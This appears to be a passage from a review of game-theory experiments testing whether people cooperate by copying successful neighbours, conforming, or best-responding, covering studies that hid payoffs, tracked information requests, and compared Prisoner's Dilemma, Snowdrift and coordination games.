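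In this experiment, copying and best response can't be told apart by the level of cooperation. Let ν be the probability that a person makes a choice that copying doesn't explain. If the best-paid person in every neighbourhood is a defector, a cooperator who reconsiders switches with probability 1 - ν and a defector with probability ν. The cooperator share x then changes at rate ν - x, with time measured in reconsiderations per person. The same equation holds if people know that defecting pays more but cooperate with probability ν, without looking at anyone's payoff.

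The same problem affects attempts to count how often people copy. *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation* describes an experiment from April 2009 in which 169 students in Madrid played with eight neighbours each. Mutual cooperation paid 7 cents, defecting against a cooperator paid 10, and meeting a defector paid nothing. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* reports that more than 70 per cent of actions in such an experiment matched the choice of the best-paid neighbour. With only two actions, however, random choices would match half the time on average.

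In simulations with these payoffs, when everyone copied the best neighbour, cooperation either disappeared or became almost universal, depending on the initial state. It never settled at the level the experimenters observed. The aggregate outcome can therefore rule out a learning rule even when most individual choices seem to fit it.

Grujic, Rohl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent strategy updating in spatial and non-spatial behavioral experiments*, analysed 400 players in 15 fixed and 10 changing groups, probably from the same experiment as Traulsen and colleagues. About 75 per cent of choices matched the best-paid neighbour's. But defection was almost always the best-paid strategy, so even players who defected out of habit or after reading the payoff table seemed to be copying.

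### Hiding the neighbours' payoffs

Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, tested whether people use payoff information by withholding it from some players. They had 144 people play 50 rounds on 4 × 4 grids with payoffs R = 5, S = 0, T = 6 and P = 1. Eighty saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, and the other 64 saw only the choices.

Cooperation fell from about 50 to about 30 per cent within ten rounds, both when people saw only choices and when they also saw earnings. Neither the distribution of cooperation nor that of earnings differed significantly between the two conditions, but payoff information did affect how individuals switched. For every ten points more that neighbours had earned, the odds of switching rose by about 30 per cent when people saw only choices and by about 90 per cent when they also saw earnings.

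People who couldn't see their neighbours' payoffs couldn't copy according to them, yet their switches still followed the payoff difference. An exploited cooperator, for example, earns less than the neighbours and has a reason to defect without knowing what they earn. A correlation between switching and payoff differences, like the one on which the Fermi curve rests, therefore overstates how much people copy. Only the increase in that correlation when payoffs are shown is evidence of copying, and Grujić and Lenaerts acknowledge that seeing others earn more could also have made people angry or envious.

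A regression on all decisions also showed slightly less cooperation when people saw earnings, but it treated each person's 50 decisions as separate observations, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

*Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) reached a different conclusion by testing which learning rules could reproduce the known experimental results. Only reinforcement learning, in which people repeat what has worked for them, reproduced all these results. Adding random changes of behaviour did not alter this unless the changes were large and frequent. But reinforcement learning ignores other people's earnings, so it predicts the same behaviour whether or not people can see them. It may explain how much people cooperate but miss part of the reason they switch between cooperating and defecting.

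### People who look at payoffs and people who look at choices

Experimenters can record what people look at before they choose, instead of inferring a rule from their switches. Van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015) did this in *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*. They put 200 participants into groups of five for 20 rounds each of a social dilemma, a coordination game, an "evasion" game similar to Snowdrift, and a task without interaction. Before each choice, a participant could pay a small fee for up to four pieces of information about the others.

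Participants used 87 per cent of their requests to look at either the latest choices of all four group members or both the choice and the payoff of two of them. Of the 145 people who asked for information in all three games, 69 always favoured choices and 23 always favoured payoffs. These preferences were similar a month later, when van den Berg and colleagues sorted 160 of the participants into 16 groups of people who looked at choices, 8 of people who looked at payoffs and 8 mixed groups.

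In the social dilemma, the groups that looked at choices cooperated significantly more and earned more than the groups that looked at payoffs. In the first round, their cooperation rates were almost the same, at 36 and 35 per cent respectively. This makes it less likely that the groups differed because one kind of person is kinder, but sorting people by the information they tend to look at still gives weaker evidence than assigning the information at random.

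Looking at success hurt the group because comparing payoffs made defecting look more than twice as profitable as it was. In the first part, a defector earned 20 points more on average than a cooperator in the same group. But a person who switched from cooperating to defecting gained only 8 points, because the switch also lowered their own share of the group return by 12. Because of random noise in the payoffs, a cooperator still earned more than a defector about a quarter of the time.

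People who had seen payoffs responded roughly as models of success-based copying assume. Both cooperators and defectors were more likely to switch the more the other option had earned, though they tended to ignore small differences in payoff.

Participants who saw only other players' choices did not behave like conformists. Cooperators were more likely to keep cooperating if they saw more cooperators, but defectors switched to cooperation about 35 per cent of the time, however many cooperators they saw. Cooperation remained at an intermediate level in the experiment, whereas under the majority-of-three rule one strategy eventually takes over.

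Much of that cooperation did not depend on social information, which people requested in only about 36 per cent of rounds. In the other rounds, 37 per cent of previous cooperators switched to defection and 16 per cent of previous defectors switched to cooperation. If people always behaved this way, the share of cooperators would settle at 0.16/(0.16 + 0.37), or about 30 per cent.

Differences between people also make it harder to analyse a whole population. Van den Berg and colleagues mention a study of 14 Indian villages that found no support for either conformism or success-based learning. They object that its statistical analysis assumed everyone learns in the same way, so it could have missed both rules if some villagers used one and some used the other.

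People may also change how they learn. *When groups attract* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people preferred the learning rule that had predicted rewards more reliably in their own experience. A preference that is stable over one month could still change over a longer period, or when the payoffs change.

### Prisoner's Dilemma against Snowdrift

*Social Learning Strategies and Cooperative Behaviour* (Watson, Morgan and colleagues, 2021) compared two of the games in an online experiment with 286 people. Groups of four played six rounds. Each person could contribute 0 to 10 units to a pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. In the Snowdrift version, nobody received points for the round if the pot contained fewer than 10 units. About half of the participants could see information about their group, including its average contribution, its highest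 earner and the person who had scored best in a quiz before the game. Copying the top quiz scorer would indicate a bias towards prestige.

Experiments can distinguish learning rules better when people choose a contribution from 0 to 10 than when they choose between two strategies. Once the pot reaches the required amount, the person who contributes least always earns most. People who copy success therefore move towards the lowest contribution, while people who conform move towards the average. Someone who contributes less than average would raise their contribution if they conform, but lower it or keep it the same if they copy success.

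Contributions averaged about 6 and hardly changed between rounds. Watson and colleagues fitted eight statistical models, one for each combination of the three biases, and divided a total weight of 1 among them according to how well each should predict new data. The two best models both included copying of success and had a combined weight of 0.61. The four models with conformity had a combined weight of 0.10, and the model without social learning had 0.14. The best model's lead over the model without social learning was small compared with its uncertainty, so the evidence for copying success is modest, and the evidence for the other two biases is weaker.

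People contributed on average 0.39 units more in the Snowdrift version, but the estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no difference. They also did not seem to learn differently in the two games. This is unsurprising because the two versions offered almost the same incentives in practice. Four people who contribute 6 each put 24 units in the pot, more than twice the required 10. Each extra unit then returned only half a unit to its contributor in either game, so contributing nothing was the best reply in both. The games differ only when the other three contribute fewer than 10 units in total. A higher requirement or a smaller return on contributions would have been more likely to bring groups into the range where the rules lead to different outcomes.

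In a simulation based on the fitted behaviour, contributions stayed at about 5.7. They depended much more on people's general willingness to contribute than on social learning. Contributions declined only when Watson and colleagues let this willingness spread according to payoffs.

In earlier experiments where people chose between two options, they usually cooperated more in Snowdrift than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Five of the seven rules at the start of this section lead to the same ranking, so this result rules out few of them. Changing the cost of shovelling would distinguish the rules better. If the total labour cost falls from 4 to 2, the stable share of shovellers rises from 33 to 75 per cent under proportional imitation. Under "imitate if better" it stays at 50 per cent, because the order of the payoffs doesn't change.

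### Separate roles and starting shares

A Snowdrift game with two roles can distinguish between other rules. Proportional imitation and best response lead to a mix of strategies when there is one population, but to a one-sided outcome when there are two. Trying each strategy twice, or using a sharp standard of 2.5, leads to a mix in both cases.

In 2011, Ryan Oprea, Keith Henwood and Daniel Friedman compared one-population and two-population versions of a Hawk-Dove game played in continuous time. When participants belonged to one population, their choices came close to the mixed Nash equilibrium. When the same people were split into two populations, they moved clearly towards one population playing hawk and the other playing dove. This counts against rules that produce a mix regardless of roles, but it doesn't distinguish proportional imitation from best response, since both lead to the same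 split.

In Coordination games, the starting share should decide the outcome, and the most informative starting shares are those for which the rules predict different outcomes. With the payoffs of the running example, these lie between 50 and 67 per cent deer hunters. From there, proportional imitation leads everyone to hunt hare, whereas "imitate if better" and the majority-of-three rule lead everyone to hunt deer. A population that starts at 20 or 90 per cent ends up in the same state under all three rules.

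The coordination game that van den Berg and colleagues used has such a range too. The two options earn the same when three of the five group members choose A, and everyone does best if all choose B. If people choose at random in the first round, 31 per cent of groups start with exactly three members choosing A. In these groups, someone who compares average payoffs has no reason to prefer either option, but someone who follows the majority chooses A and helps to lead the group to the worse outcome. Van den Berg and colleagues analysed only the social dilemma in detail, so their conclusions about the two kinds of learner do not extend to the coordination game.

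Varying the starting shares of each strategy can't distinguish best response from the logit rule if people are very sensitive to payoffs, because the two rules then have almost the same tipping point. Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck varied the stakes instead, in a 2001 experiment with three stag hunt games. The tipping point was the same in all three, but the games differed in how much a player gained by choosing the better reply. A larger gain makes mistakes rarer under the logit rule but doesn't change the outcome under best response. The size of the gain helped explain what participants chose. Proportional imitation could also explain this, because people who copy in proportion to payoff differences switch more slowly when those differences are small, and a session may end before they reach an equilibrium. Longer sessions would distinguish the two explanations, because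 slower copying eventually leads to the same state, while more frequent mistakes can change it.
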